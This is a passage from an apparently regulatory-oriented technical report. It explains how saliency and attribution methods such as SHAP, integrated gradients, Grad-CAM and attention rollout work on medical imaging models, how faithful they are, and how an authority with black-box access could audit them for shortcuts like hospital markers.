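SHAP scores also depend on how a missing feature is defined. Lundberg and Lee average the model's output over the feature's likely values, given the features that are present. Suppose a model responds only to the opacity, with an output of 0.90 if it is present and 0.10 if it is not. In its data, half the patients have both the opacity and the marker, and half have neither. An X-ray with the marker therefore also has the opacity, so knowing that the marker is present raises the expected output from 0.50 to 0.90. SHAP gives each feature a score of 0.20, although the model ignores the marker.

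Lundberg and Lee also describe a simpler approximation, which fills in missing features independently of those that are present. It gives the opacity a score of 0.40 and the marker a score of 0. It is better for detecting shortcuts, although it can produce unusual combinations, such as one patient's lungs with another hospital's marker.

### Dividing the image into regions

Region size matters too. Suppose the marker consists of two letters, and the software treats each letter as a separate region. The model might need both letters to recognise the hospital, or either one might be enough:

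| Regions | Occlusion: opacity | Occlusion: marker | Shapley: opacity | Shapley: marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole marker as one region | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Two letters, both needed | 0.40 | 0.50 per letter | 0.33 | 0.23 per letter |
| Two letters, either enough | 0.40 | 0 per letter | 0.37 | 0.22 per letter |

If either letter of the marker is enough on its own, covering one changes nothing, so occlusion misses the marker. Shapley values detect it in both cases but split its score between the letters. The opacity then scores highest on the map, even though the marker as a whole contributes more. An auditor can correct for this by adding the scores of neighbouring regions, but only after noticing that they belong together.

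Larger regions avoid splitting the marker but are less precise. A 64-by-64-pixel square covers 8% of a 224-by-224 image, so a square in the corner might hide part of the shoulder as well as the marker. It makes sense to try several sizes, because a region that matters at only one size is suspect.

### What a map costs in queries

The table shows how many queries each method would need to produce a map of one 224-by-224-pixel X-ray. The settings for the sliding square, LIME and RISE are those Petsiuk and colleagues used to compare methods on photographs.

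| Method | Queries |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, 49 separate squares | 50 |
| Occlusion, 64-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time | 442 |
| LIME | 1,000 |
| RISE | 4,000 or 8,000, depending on the model |
| Shapley values, 49 regions, 100 random orders | about 4,800 |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | 50,177 |
| Shapley values, 49 regions, exact | about 560 trillion |

If the pneumonia software took one second per image, a RISE map with 8,000 masks would take over two hours, and maps for 200 patients would take more than 18 days. Testing a suspected marker with four versions of each X-ray would need only 800 queries for the same 200 patients. An authority could map a few X-rays to find suspicious regions, then test those regions by making controlled changes to them in a large sample.

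Some products may also reject an image that is half black. A cloud provider would almost certainly notice thousands of partly masked copies of one X-ray, so an authority that wants to keep its test covert should do the mapping last.

### Plain gradients

The remaining methods compute attribution maps from gradients, activations or attention weights. An authority with only black-box access cannot compute these maps and would depend on the ones the provider supplies. It could approximate the gradients by changing one pixel at a time, but rounded outputs would hide the resulting small changes in the score. It could not recover the activations or attention weights with any number of queries.

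Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, score each pixel by the size of its gradient:

score(pixel *i*) = |∂*f* / ∂*xᵢ*|

This method needs no baseline. The user chooses which class to explain and whether to use its probability or the score the network computes just before it. Simonyan and colleagues use the score. They also drop the sign, so their map does not show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the output.

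To get a score for a whole feature, an auditor can keep the signs, multiply each pixel's gradient by its difference from the baseline, and add up the results over the region. In the formula for the pneumonia model, this is equivalent to treating *O* and *M* as dials that fade each feature in from 0 to 1, and asking how steeply the output rises as a dial reaches 1. The slopes are

∂*f*/∂*O* = 0.3 + 0.1*M* and ∂*f*/∂*M* = 0.4 + 0.1*O*

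For the X-ray with both features, these are 0.40 and 0.50, the same as the occlusion scores. They match because the output rises in a straight line as either feature fades in while the other stays fixed. The output of a real network often does not rise this way. For example, the marker might have its full effect at half brightness, so that brightening it further changes nothing. Its gradient would then be zero, although removing it would still lower the probability by 0.50.

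### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this problem by measuring gradients along the whole path from a baseline *x′* to the image *x*:

score(pixel *i*) = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ* dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the baseline gradually turns into the X-ray. The integral is the pixel's average gradient along this path, and the first factor is the pixel's total change. In the example, *O* and *M* both equal α at every point on the path, so the slopes are 0.3 + 0.1α and 0.4 + 0.1α. Their averages are 0.35 and 0.45, the same as the Shapley values.

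This match also depends on the simple formula. Replacing *O* with *O*² throughout means that the opacity has most of its effect near full strength. The four outputs, the occlusion scores and the Shapley values stay the same, but the plain gradient for the opacity doubles to 0.80, and integrated gradients now gives 0.37 for the opacity and 0.43 for the marker. A provider's map can therefore differ from the authority's Shapley values even if neither has made a mistake.

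Sundararajan and colleagues give a more extreme case, a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero for both, integrated gradients assigns the entire output to the input of 1, while Shapley values divide it equally between the two. They consider the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

The user has to choose a baseline and a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that conveys no signal and has an output near zero, such as a black image for object recognition. The first factor in the formula is zero for any pixel that matches the baseline, so with a black baseline, completely black pixels score zero however strongly the model responds to them. This is a drawback for chest X-rays, where dark, air-filled lungs are evidence against pneumonia. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution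 Methods* (2025) separates the two factors because a high score can come from a strong gradient or just from a large distance to the baseline.

Between 20 and 300 steps are usually enough to estimate the integral to within 5%. The scores for all pixels should add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*), and an authority can check this even with black-box access. If the provider supplies the baseline image and the scores as numbers, the authority can submit both images to the product and compare the difference in outputs with the total of the scores. A mismatch would reveal too few steps, the wrong baseline or a different version of the model. A match is weak evidence that the scores are correct, since a provider could move scores from one region to another without changing the total.

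### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM uses features that the network has already extracted from the image. It was designed for convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image to produce feature maps, grids that record where each pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer because its maps respond to complex patterns and still show where those patterns are.

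The calculation has two steps. The software first computes the gradient of the class score *y* with respect to every cell of feature map *Aᵏ*, and averages these gradients to get one weight for the map:

α*ₖ* = average over cells of ∂*y* / ∂*Aᵏ*

It then adds up the feature maps, multiplied by their weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

heatmap = max(0, Σ α*ₖAᵏ*)

Suppose one feature map has a weight of 0.4 and a value of 2 in a lung cell, while another has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 3 in a corner cell. If no other map is active in those cells, the lung cell scores 0.8 and the corner cell 1.5. These scores are not changes in probability and don't add up to the output, so an authority could not compare them with the 0.35 and 0.45 above. The heatmap also omits regions that count against pneumonia, because negative totals become zero.

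The method is fast because it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and it needs no baseline. The user chooses the class and the layer. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the last layer's maps have 14 by 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to about 16 by 16 pixels of the X-ray. Enlarging the grid to the size of the X-ray produces smooth blobs that look more precise than they are. A small marker might occupy a single cell, but its blob could spread over the nearby shoulder. Earlier layers have finer grids but distinguish less well between classes.

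Several variants change the weights. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of by an average gradient. Ablation CAM switches off feature maps one at a time and measures the effect on the output. Eigen CAM extracts the main pattern the feature maps share.

### Maps for transformers

Many newer image models are transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, attention weights determine how much information each token takes from the others. Many vision transformers add a class token, which collects information from the patches and passes it to the final classifier.

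The easiest map to draw shows the class token's attention to each patch in the last layer. But by then the patches have already exchanged information. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace it back to the input. They average the attention weights of each layer's parallel "heads" into one matrix *W*. Because each token also carries its own content forward, they mix this matrix equally with the identity matrix *I*, and then multiply the results across all the layers:

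*A* = 0.5*W* + 0.5*I*

rollout = *A*(last layer) × … × *A*(first layer)

A two-layer network illustrates the difference. In the first layer, a lung patch gives 80% of its attention to the corner patch with the marker and 20% to itself, while the other tokens attend only to themselves. Averaging these weights with the identity matrix makes the lung token 60% lung and 40% corner. In the second layer, the class token gives all its attention to the lung patch. A map of the last layer would highlight only the lung, whereas rollout assigns 0.30 to the lung, 0.20 to the corner and the remaining 0.50 to the class token.

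Rollout treats attention as a measure of the share of information passed on, and it ignores the rest of each layer's calculations. It also produces the same map whichever class scores highest, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes. If a transformer reported both pneumonia and heart failure from the same input, rollout would produce the same map for both diagnoses. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) adds that a token can receive a lot of attention without being important for the final class.

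Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score for one class and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

*Rⱼ* = Σ*ₖ* (*zⱼₖ* / Σ*ⱼ zⱼₖ*) × *Rₖ*

Here *zⱼₖ* is the amount that unit *j* contributed to unit *k* in the next layer. If a unit with a relevance of 2 received 1.5 from one unit and 0.5 from another, it passes 1.5 back to the first and 0.5 to the second. The total relevance therefore stays the same from layer to layer, a principle that *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls conservation.

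The user must choose a propagation rule for each type of layer. Attention layers are difficult because the basic rule does not preserve the total there. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) adapts the rules to attention and to the connections that carry tokens forward unchanged, and produces a separate map for each class. But the rules follow the network's internal structure, so, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, two networks with identical outputs for every possible image can get different maps.

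Researchers have also combined attention with gradients to make class-specific maps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compares seven methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. Only last-layer attention and ordinary rollout do not depend on the class. The other five methods use gradients. One of these is a version of Grad-CAM that treats the patches as cells of a feature map.

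### Which methods do current studies and products use?

Grad-CAM is the most common method in much of medical imaging. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) finds that Grad-CAM and its variants dominate work on X-rays. In *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 47 of 127 studies used an explanation method, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM. Five used attention maps, three SHAP and one LIME. For brain imaging, *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) draws on two earlier surveys and finds Grad-CAM the most common, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation.

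Grad-CAM's popularity may have little to do with accuracy. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* attributes the frequent use of Grad-CAM heatmaps to how easy they are to visualise. Anyone who has the model, as developers do, can also produce them with little computation. An authority with black-box access can run LIME or RISE but not Grad-CAM, which is probably the method it will encounter most often.

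Some researchers use several methods together. *Interpretable Deep Learning Models for Breast Cancer Diagnosis Using Medical Imaging* (2026) applies Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and XRAI, which sums integrated gradients over image regions. If the resulting maps disagree, it may be because they measure different things, as the scores for the pneumonia model do.

Much less is known about products on sale. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies published up to the end of 2024. Of these, 305 relied on explanations added to a finished model, most often visual ones. Only 45 reported building their system into decision-support software, and few of those systems reached hospitals. Counts of research papers are therefore a poor guide to which explanations radiologists see.

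Many radiology products draw a box around a suspected abnormality, and the box is easy to mistake for an attribution. It may come from a network trained to locate abnormalities, in which case it is another output, or it may come from a heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues, for example, made boxes by keeping every part of a Grad-CAM map above 15% of its maximum and enclosing the largest connected area. A radiologist could not tell the two kinds of box apart by looking, so the authority would need the technical documentation.

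In *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), staff of the US Food and Drug Administration propose a standard format for such documentation, a card for each device that names the explanation method, the software version, the intended users and the known cases in which the method fails. To reproduce a map, an authority would also need the settings that changed the scores above: the class, the baseline, the regions or layer, the number of samples and the colour scale.

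## Do saliency maps show what a diagnostic model used?

A correctly calculated map can still fail to show what the model used. Nobody knows exactly which pixels a network relied on, so researchers test maps indirectly. They scramble the model's parameters to see whether the map changes, delete the highlighted pixels to see whether the output changes, or compare the map with a radiologist's outline. Most of the well-known tests date from 2018 to 2022. Three studies from 2026 applied similar tests to medical images, and one found that the details of a test can change which map scores best.

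### Randomising the model's weights

A saliency map that explains a trained model should change when what the model has learned is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step they redrew the map for the same image and measured how similar it was to the original map. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about the objects, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

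Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. It works like a plain gradient but discards negative values as it moves back through the network, which gives sharper pictures. Its maps barely changed when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a trained model. On an X-ray, such a map might trace the ribs, the heart and the letters of the marker regardless of what the model had learned.

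Integrated gradients gave mixed results. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so features of the input image can remain visible in the map. When the comparison took into account whether each score was positive or negative, the resemblance to the original map disappeared almost at once. Many heatmaps show only the size of the scores, so an authority should ask for their signs too.

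Passing the test shows little. A method that scattered spots over the image according to the model's weights would pass, because new weights would move the spots. Failing isn't always conclusive either, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can confound the result. Guided backpropagation passed when the paper repeated the test using images with more than one object and models each trained to classify only one of them.

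*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) applied the weight test to chest X-ray models. A method passed if, after the model's weights were randomised, its maps resembled the originals less than the maps of two random patients resembled each other. Six of eight methods passed on a pneumonia model, but only three passed on a pneumothorax model. Guided backpropagation passed on both. A method's result on one model is therefore a poor guide to its result on another, so the provider should run the test on the model it sells. An authority can ask for the results, but would need the weights to repeat the test.

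### Deleting and restoring pixels

Deletion tests change the image instead of the model. The auditor removes the highest-scoring parts first, records the output after each step and calculates the area under the resulting curve. If the map is faithful, the output falls quickly and the area is small.

In the running example, an X-ray with both the opacity and the marker gets 0.90. Deleting the marker and then the opacity lowers the output to 0.40 and then to 0.10, which gives an area of 0.45. Deleting the opacity first lowers it to 0.50 and then to 0.10, which gives an area of 0.50. A smaller area is better in this test, so a map that ranks the marker first scores better. This is the correct result because the marker has the larger effect. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-scoring parts first, so a larger area is better. The map that ranks the marker first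 also scores better on this test, with an area of 0.50 compared with 0.45.

An authority with black-box access can run these tests on any map the provider supplies. Deleting the image in steps of 5% takes only 21 queries per map.

As with covering a single region, the altered images may look unlike anything in the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested this effect on a network that classified 76.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network had failed mainly because they were unfamiliar.

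### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called remove-and-retrain. They removed the pixels that a map marked as most important from every training and test image, trained new networks on the altered images, and measured how far accuracy fell. If the map is good, accuracy should fall steeply. They repeated this for 18 methods and variants on three collections of photographs, training five networks each time.

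Hooker and colleagues found that plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels, and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps of 15 noisy copies of each image, did much better. The study did not test Grad-CAM, so its results do not cover all saliency maps, although people sometimes cite them as if they did.

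*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested Grad-CAM on a collection of small photographs. Removing the pixels it highlighted reduced accuracy, whereas with integrated gradients accuracy was maintained until 70% of the pixels had been removed. The researchers suspected that the test favours smooth maps. When they smoothed the maps from their own method, its result became similar to Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version for a 2026 workshop, also finds that the test favours smooth maps. This is probably because removing the pixels highlighted by a scattered map leaves neighbouring pixels from which a new network can infer the missing ones, while removing those highlighted by a smooth map removes whole objects.

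Remove-and-retrain is also badly suited to finding shortcuts. Suppose the pneumonia model relies entirely on the marker, and a faithful map highlights the marker in every X-ray. If the tester removes all the markers and trains a new model, it can learn to use opacities instead. Accuracy may hardly fall, so the faithful map would get a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features and suggest removing increasing shares of the pixels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the redundant features are gone. To do any of this, an authority would need the provider's training data and code, and a great deal of computing time.

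### A breast MRI study of the tests themselves

Poolpol and colleagues asked in 2026 whether the ranking of saliency methods depends on how the tester deletes part of an image. Their transformer sorted breast MRI scans into three groups: no lesion, benign and malignant. They ran deletion tests on 116 scans, removing patches in four ways. Two replaced each patch with a value far darker or far brighter than anything in the test scans. A third used the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, needed no replacement value because it stopped the transformer from using the patch.

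The table gives the area under the deletion curve for three of the methods and for a random ranking of patches. Lower is better.

| Ranking of patches | Extreme dark | Extreme bright | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
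| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With extreme dark patches, the random ranking did about as well as any method, probably because the patches disrupted the model wherever they were placed. A tester who used only this version might conclude that all the maps were worthless. With attention masking, Grad-CAM was far better than random. HiResCAM, which had been slightly worse than random, was now clearly better than random too.

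Poolpol and colleagues also found that comparing class-specific maps with maps that ignore the class can be unfair. In the attention-masking test, where lower scores are better, Grad-CAM's 0.336 looks much better than last-layer attention's 0.407. But when they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its score worsened to 0.475. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage seems to have come from having the class specified.

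The best method also depended on how the maps were scored. Over the whole deletion curve, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout tied. Rollout was slightly ahead over the first 30% of deletions, and Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on insertion, though the uncertainty intervals overlapped. Despite their similar scores, the two methods produced noticeably different maps for scans without lesions. These results come from one model with an accuracy of only 57%, so the ranking may not hold for other products.

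An authority that receives any deletion score should ask what replaced the deleted pixels and how a random ranking scored under the same conditions. Attention masking requires access to the model's internals, so an authority without that access would have to compare results across several replacement values, as it would when covering a single region.

### Repeatability and agreement between methods

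Arun and colleagues also tested repeatability. They trained two networks of the same design from different random starting weights and compared their maps of the same X-rays, scoring similarity from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). For pneumonia, the scores ranged from 0.27 for SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of noisy copies of an image, to 0.84 for XRAI, which scores whole regions. Between networks of different designs, the scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.75.

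Low repeatability would be a problem for a radiologist if the highlighted area moved after every update, but it is ambiguous evidence about faithfulness. Two networks with the same accuracy can rely on different features, for example if only one learned to use the marker, and faithful maps of them should then differ. High repeatability is ambiguous too. XRAI was the most repeatable method but failed the weight-randomisation test on both datasets, which suggests that part of its consistency came from the X-ray and not from what the networks had learned.

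A provider may also offer several saliency methods that agree, but they can agree because they share a flaw. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, so it will tend to highlight the same edges as guided backpropagation. Disagreement doesn't prove an error, but it can help the auditor choose the next test. If one map highlights the lung and another highlights the corner of the image, both areas are worth altering to see whether the output changes.

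### Overlap with radiologists' outlines

Many medical studies judge saliency maps by how well they locate the abnormality. Arun and colleagues treated each pixel's attribution as a prediction of whether the pixel lay inside a radiologist's box around the pneumonia, and scored these predictions from 0 to 1. The eight saliency methods they tested scored between 0.16 and 0.52, while a network trained to draw such boxes scored 0.60.

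Another comparison used the average of all the boxes in the training and validation data as the map. This average was the same for every patient and involved no model, but it scored 0.47, higher than every method except XRAI. Pneumonia tends to occur in similar parts of the image, so a map can overlap with disease fairly well without containing any information about the patient or the model.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared seven methods with human performance in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and a separate group outlined them again as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the first outlines was on average 27% lower than the second group's. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places, and it reached 76%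 for lung lesions. But for consolidation, the finding closest to pneumonia, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56% higher than the human benchmark.

Saporta and colleagues point out that it is difficult to know whether the model or the map is responsible for poor overlap. Their networks were excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes, with an AUC of 0.97, but Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the device's outline only 36% of the time. The map may have been wrong, or the networks may have used something that usually accompanies a device, in which case a faithful map's hottest point should fall outside the outline.

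In 2026, Akter and colleagues tested whether better overlap makes maps more faithful. They trained two versions of the brain tumour network described above. One received ordinary training, and the other was also rewarded when flipping or cropping an MRI image changed its Grad-CAM map in the same way. Neither version's training used the tumour outlines. They then compared the maps in five rounds, each with different test patients.

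| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest pixel inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% | Higher |
| Share of attribution inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% | Higher |
| Insertion area | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion area | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Score for removing whole regions | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

Both measures of overlap improved. Of the three faithfulness measures, one improved, one worsened and one stayed the same. The differences in insertion and deletion were no larger than the typical variation between rounds, so the study does not prove that faithfulness stayed constant, but it does show that a provider cannot present a gain in overlap as a gain in faithfulness. The new training also complicates the comparison because it changed the network as well as its maps. A network less affected by missing pixels would get a worse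 deletion score even if its map were equally faithful.

For pituitary tumours, both versions named the tumour type correctly more than 94% of the time, but less than 6% of the attribution fell inside the tumour. Overlap alone does not show whether the networks relied on the clues outside the tumour described above or Grad-CAM missed the part of the tumour they used.

### An audit of vision-language models

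Newer medical products may use vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and generate an answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, audited the heatmaps of several such models on chest X-rays. They used three tests:

- Whether attention fell inside a radiologist's box more than inside boxes that the researchers had moved or placed at random, on 637 X-rays.
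- How much of the attribution fell inside radiologists' detailed outlines, on 643 X-rays.
- Whether the map gave high scores to the patches that mattered when covered. The researchers usually divided each X-ray into 256 patches, covered them one at a time with grey and recorded the change in the model's preference for its answer.

Every vision-language model whose heatmaps were audited failed at least one test. For the basic version of Google's medical model MedGemma, attention covered the radiologist's box less well than it covered any of the misplaced boxes. No method put more than 22% of its attribution inside the detailed outlines for any of these models.

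In the patch test, a correlation of 1 means that the map ranked the patches in the order of their effects, and 0 means no relationship. The three main versions of MedGemma scored between −0.17 and −0.05, and Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, scored −0.12. These values are small but statistically distinguishable from zero. On a second dataset, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive, at about 0.05 to 0.06. The maps therefore contained almost no information about which patches mattered.

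LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but this was because it hardly used the X-ray. It gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when it received only the question. Covering patches of the image had almost no effect, so a saliency map had little to explain. An authority can easily check for this by submitting the same question with a blank image or another patient's X-ray.

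For MedGemma, maps from raw attention, attention rollout, a combination of gradients and attention, and integrated gradients all correlated negatively with the size of the patches' effects, so a vote among these four methods would probably not have helped. The patch test has the same limits as other tests that cover part of an image, but none of the other fillings the researchers tried in place of grey produced a positive correlation.

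The audit also contains the best recent evidence in favour of saliency maps. Sadanandan and Behzadan included two conventional chest X-ray classifiers as controls, using Grad-CAM to explain their outputs. They report that both passed all three tests, but give detailed results only for the outlines on both classifiers and an insertion test on one. On the outlines, the maps beat shuffled versions of themselves on every measure (p < 0.0001). In the insertion test, restoring the highlighted regions first gave an area under the curve of 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order.

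The pneumonia model is a classifier of this kind, so this result is more relevant to it than the vision-language models' failures are. A Grad-CAM map of such a model can contain information about both the disease and the model, though the amount may be modest. The gain in the insertion test was only 0.024, and about 21% of one classifier's attribution fell inside the outlines, about the same as for the best vision-language map. The published results do not include the patch-by-patch correlation for either classifier.

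One specialist model, CheXagent, did not provide attention maps, so the researchers tested it by covering the radiologist's box, then a random area of the same size, and comparing the effects. Covering the box had a much larger effect on one dataset, but they found no clear difference on the other. An authority could use this test on any product that accepts altered images, even if the provider supplies no heatmap.

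### A heatmap on the lung and a heatmap on the marker

Suppose the provider shows the authority a heatmap with a red patch over the opacity in a patient's right lung. The patch is weaker evidence that the model used the opacity than it appears to be. It may be there because the method traces structures in any X-ray, or because pneumonia usually appears in that area. For many patients, the average box in Arun and colleagues' study would have looked just as convincing.

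Even a faithful map shows where the influential pixels are but not which of their properties the model used. The pixels over the lung also carry information about contrast, the patient's position and the hospital's equipment. In the study of hospital recognition described above, most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital. A model that relied on signs of the hospital could therefore have a faithful map centred on the lung. To find out whether the model uses signs of the disease, the auditor needs to test it with a controlled change to the opacity.

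A red patch over the marker is more useful, because the auditor can easily test the shortcut it suggests. But it can be a false alarm. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag to X-rays of children's hands and trained some networks to rely on it, while other networks ignored it. They compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity scale on which 1 means identical. Maps from the four attribution methods averaged between 0.65 and 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag, and still averaged between 0.46 and 0.61 for networks that ignored it.

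The researchers knew which networks relied on the tag because they had added it to X-rays that did not have it and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the tag. They classed a network as reliant if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time. The same test on the pneumonia model would give an authority a more reliable answer than the heatmap that prompted it.

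A model may still use the marker even if the saliency map does not highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues recommend drawing maps for images that contain the suspected feature, using the class that the feature is thought to favour. Even then, the methods worked poorly when the shortcut was a blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) disputed part of this pessimism in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They showed that the similarity scores are hard to interpret, because a heatmap of pure noise could score almost as well as an ideal one. They then trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without, and trained another network to tell the two groups apart from their heatmaps. On simple images of shapes, it was right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the shortcut, compared with 50% for guessing. The heatmaps therefore contained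 traces of the shortcut, but often in a form that people could not see. An authority could not easily copy this method, because it would have to think of the shortcut in advance and train many models with it for comparison.

### Do people notice faults?

A heatmap protects patients only if the person reading it recognises a fault and acts on it. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that classified dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some of the models relied on a shortcut, and the researchers warned only some participants that this might happen.

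Participants who saw no explanation gave the faulty models a median rating of 4. Those who saw heatmaps gave them a median rating of 3, whether or not they had received the warning. The heatmaps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the models. The only group that rejected them had both the warning and a different kind of explanation, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user names in advance. That group's median rating was 2.

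The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 randomised trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. In the trial, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read real cases of respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time. Half of them received heatmaps along with the AI's predictions.

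Some of the predictions came from deliberately biased models, one of which gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted bones and other areas outside the lungs, so the evidence of the fault was in plain view. The results were as follows:

| AI shown to clinicians | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
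| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered only about 2 points of the loss. The 95% interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial does not rule out a useful benefit, but most of the harm clearly remained. Unlike in the failures above, the heatmaps correctly showed that the models relied on the wrong part of the body, but many clinicians still accepted the diagnosis.

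More recent studies have mostly tested whether heatmaps help when the model is good. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen every image once, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. The comparison also does not test whether they would have noticed a shortcut.

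Opinions of heatmaps vary between specialties. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study, radiologists considered heatmaps essential. One said the heatmap boosted their confidence "because I can see what it saw". The tests above call that inference into question. Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* rated saliency maps the least effective type of explanation overall. Some complained that the maps highlighted obvious anatomy and neglected the transitional areas where surgery is most dangerous.

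*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attribution maps often improved clinicians' perceptions of the AI, but their effect on decisions and overreliance was less clear. Explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts had more promising results in several studies. The review calls the evidence methodologically fragile and rates any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias, which would include the CT study with three radiologists. If a provider cites its heatmaps as a safeguard against shortcuts, an authority should ask for a trial in which clinicians used them to catch a faulty model.

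## What can input-output evidence never settle?

Better methods may avoid some failures of saliency maps, but other limits are mathematical and would remain. Two models can compute exactly the same function in different ways, so no query can tell them apart. Models that agree on every image in a test can disagree on images outside it. Even a correctly calculated attribution may not show whether the output would rise or fall if a feature changed slightly. For a market surveillance authority, disagreement outside the test is the most serious of these limits, because the test can miss errors that affect patients.

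### Different computations, identical outputs

Suppose a program receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and returns the larger. One version compares them and returns the bigger one. Another version calculates

(*a* + *b* + |*a* − *b*|) / 2

where |*a* − *b*| is the distance between the numbers. For 3 and 7, this gives (10 + 4) / 2, or 7. The formula works because half the sum is the midpoint between the numbers, and adding half the distance leads from there to the larger one.

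If both numbers are brightness values from 0 to 255, an auditor could submit all 65,536 pairs and still not know which version had produced the answers. With fractions, tiny rounding errors might reveal the second version, but in exact arithmetic the two always give the same answers. Attribution methods can't distinguish them either, because Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs and integrated gradients only on its gradients, and two models that agree everywhere have the same outputs and gradients.

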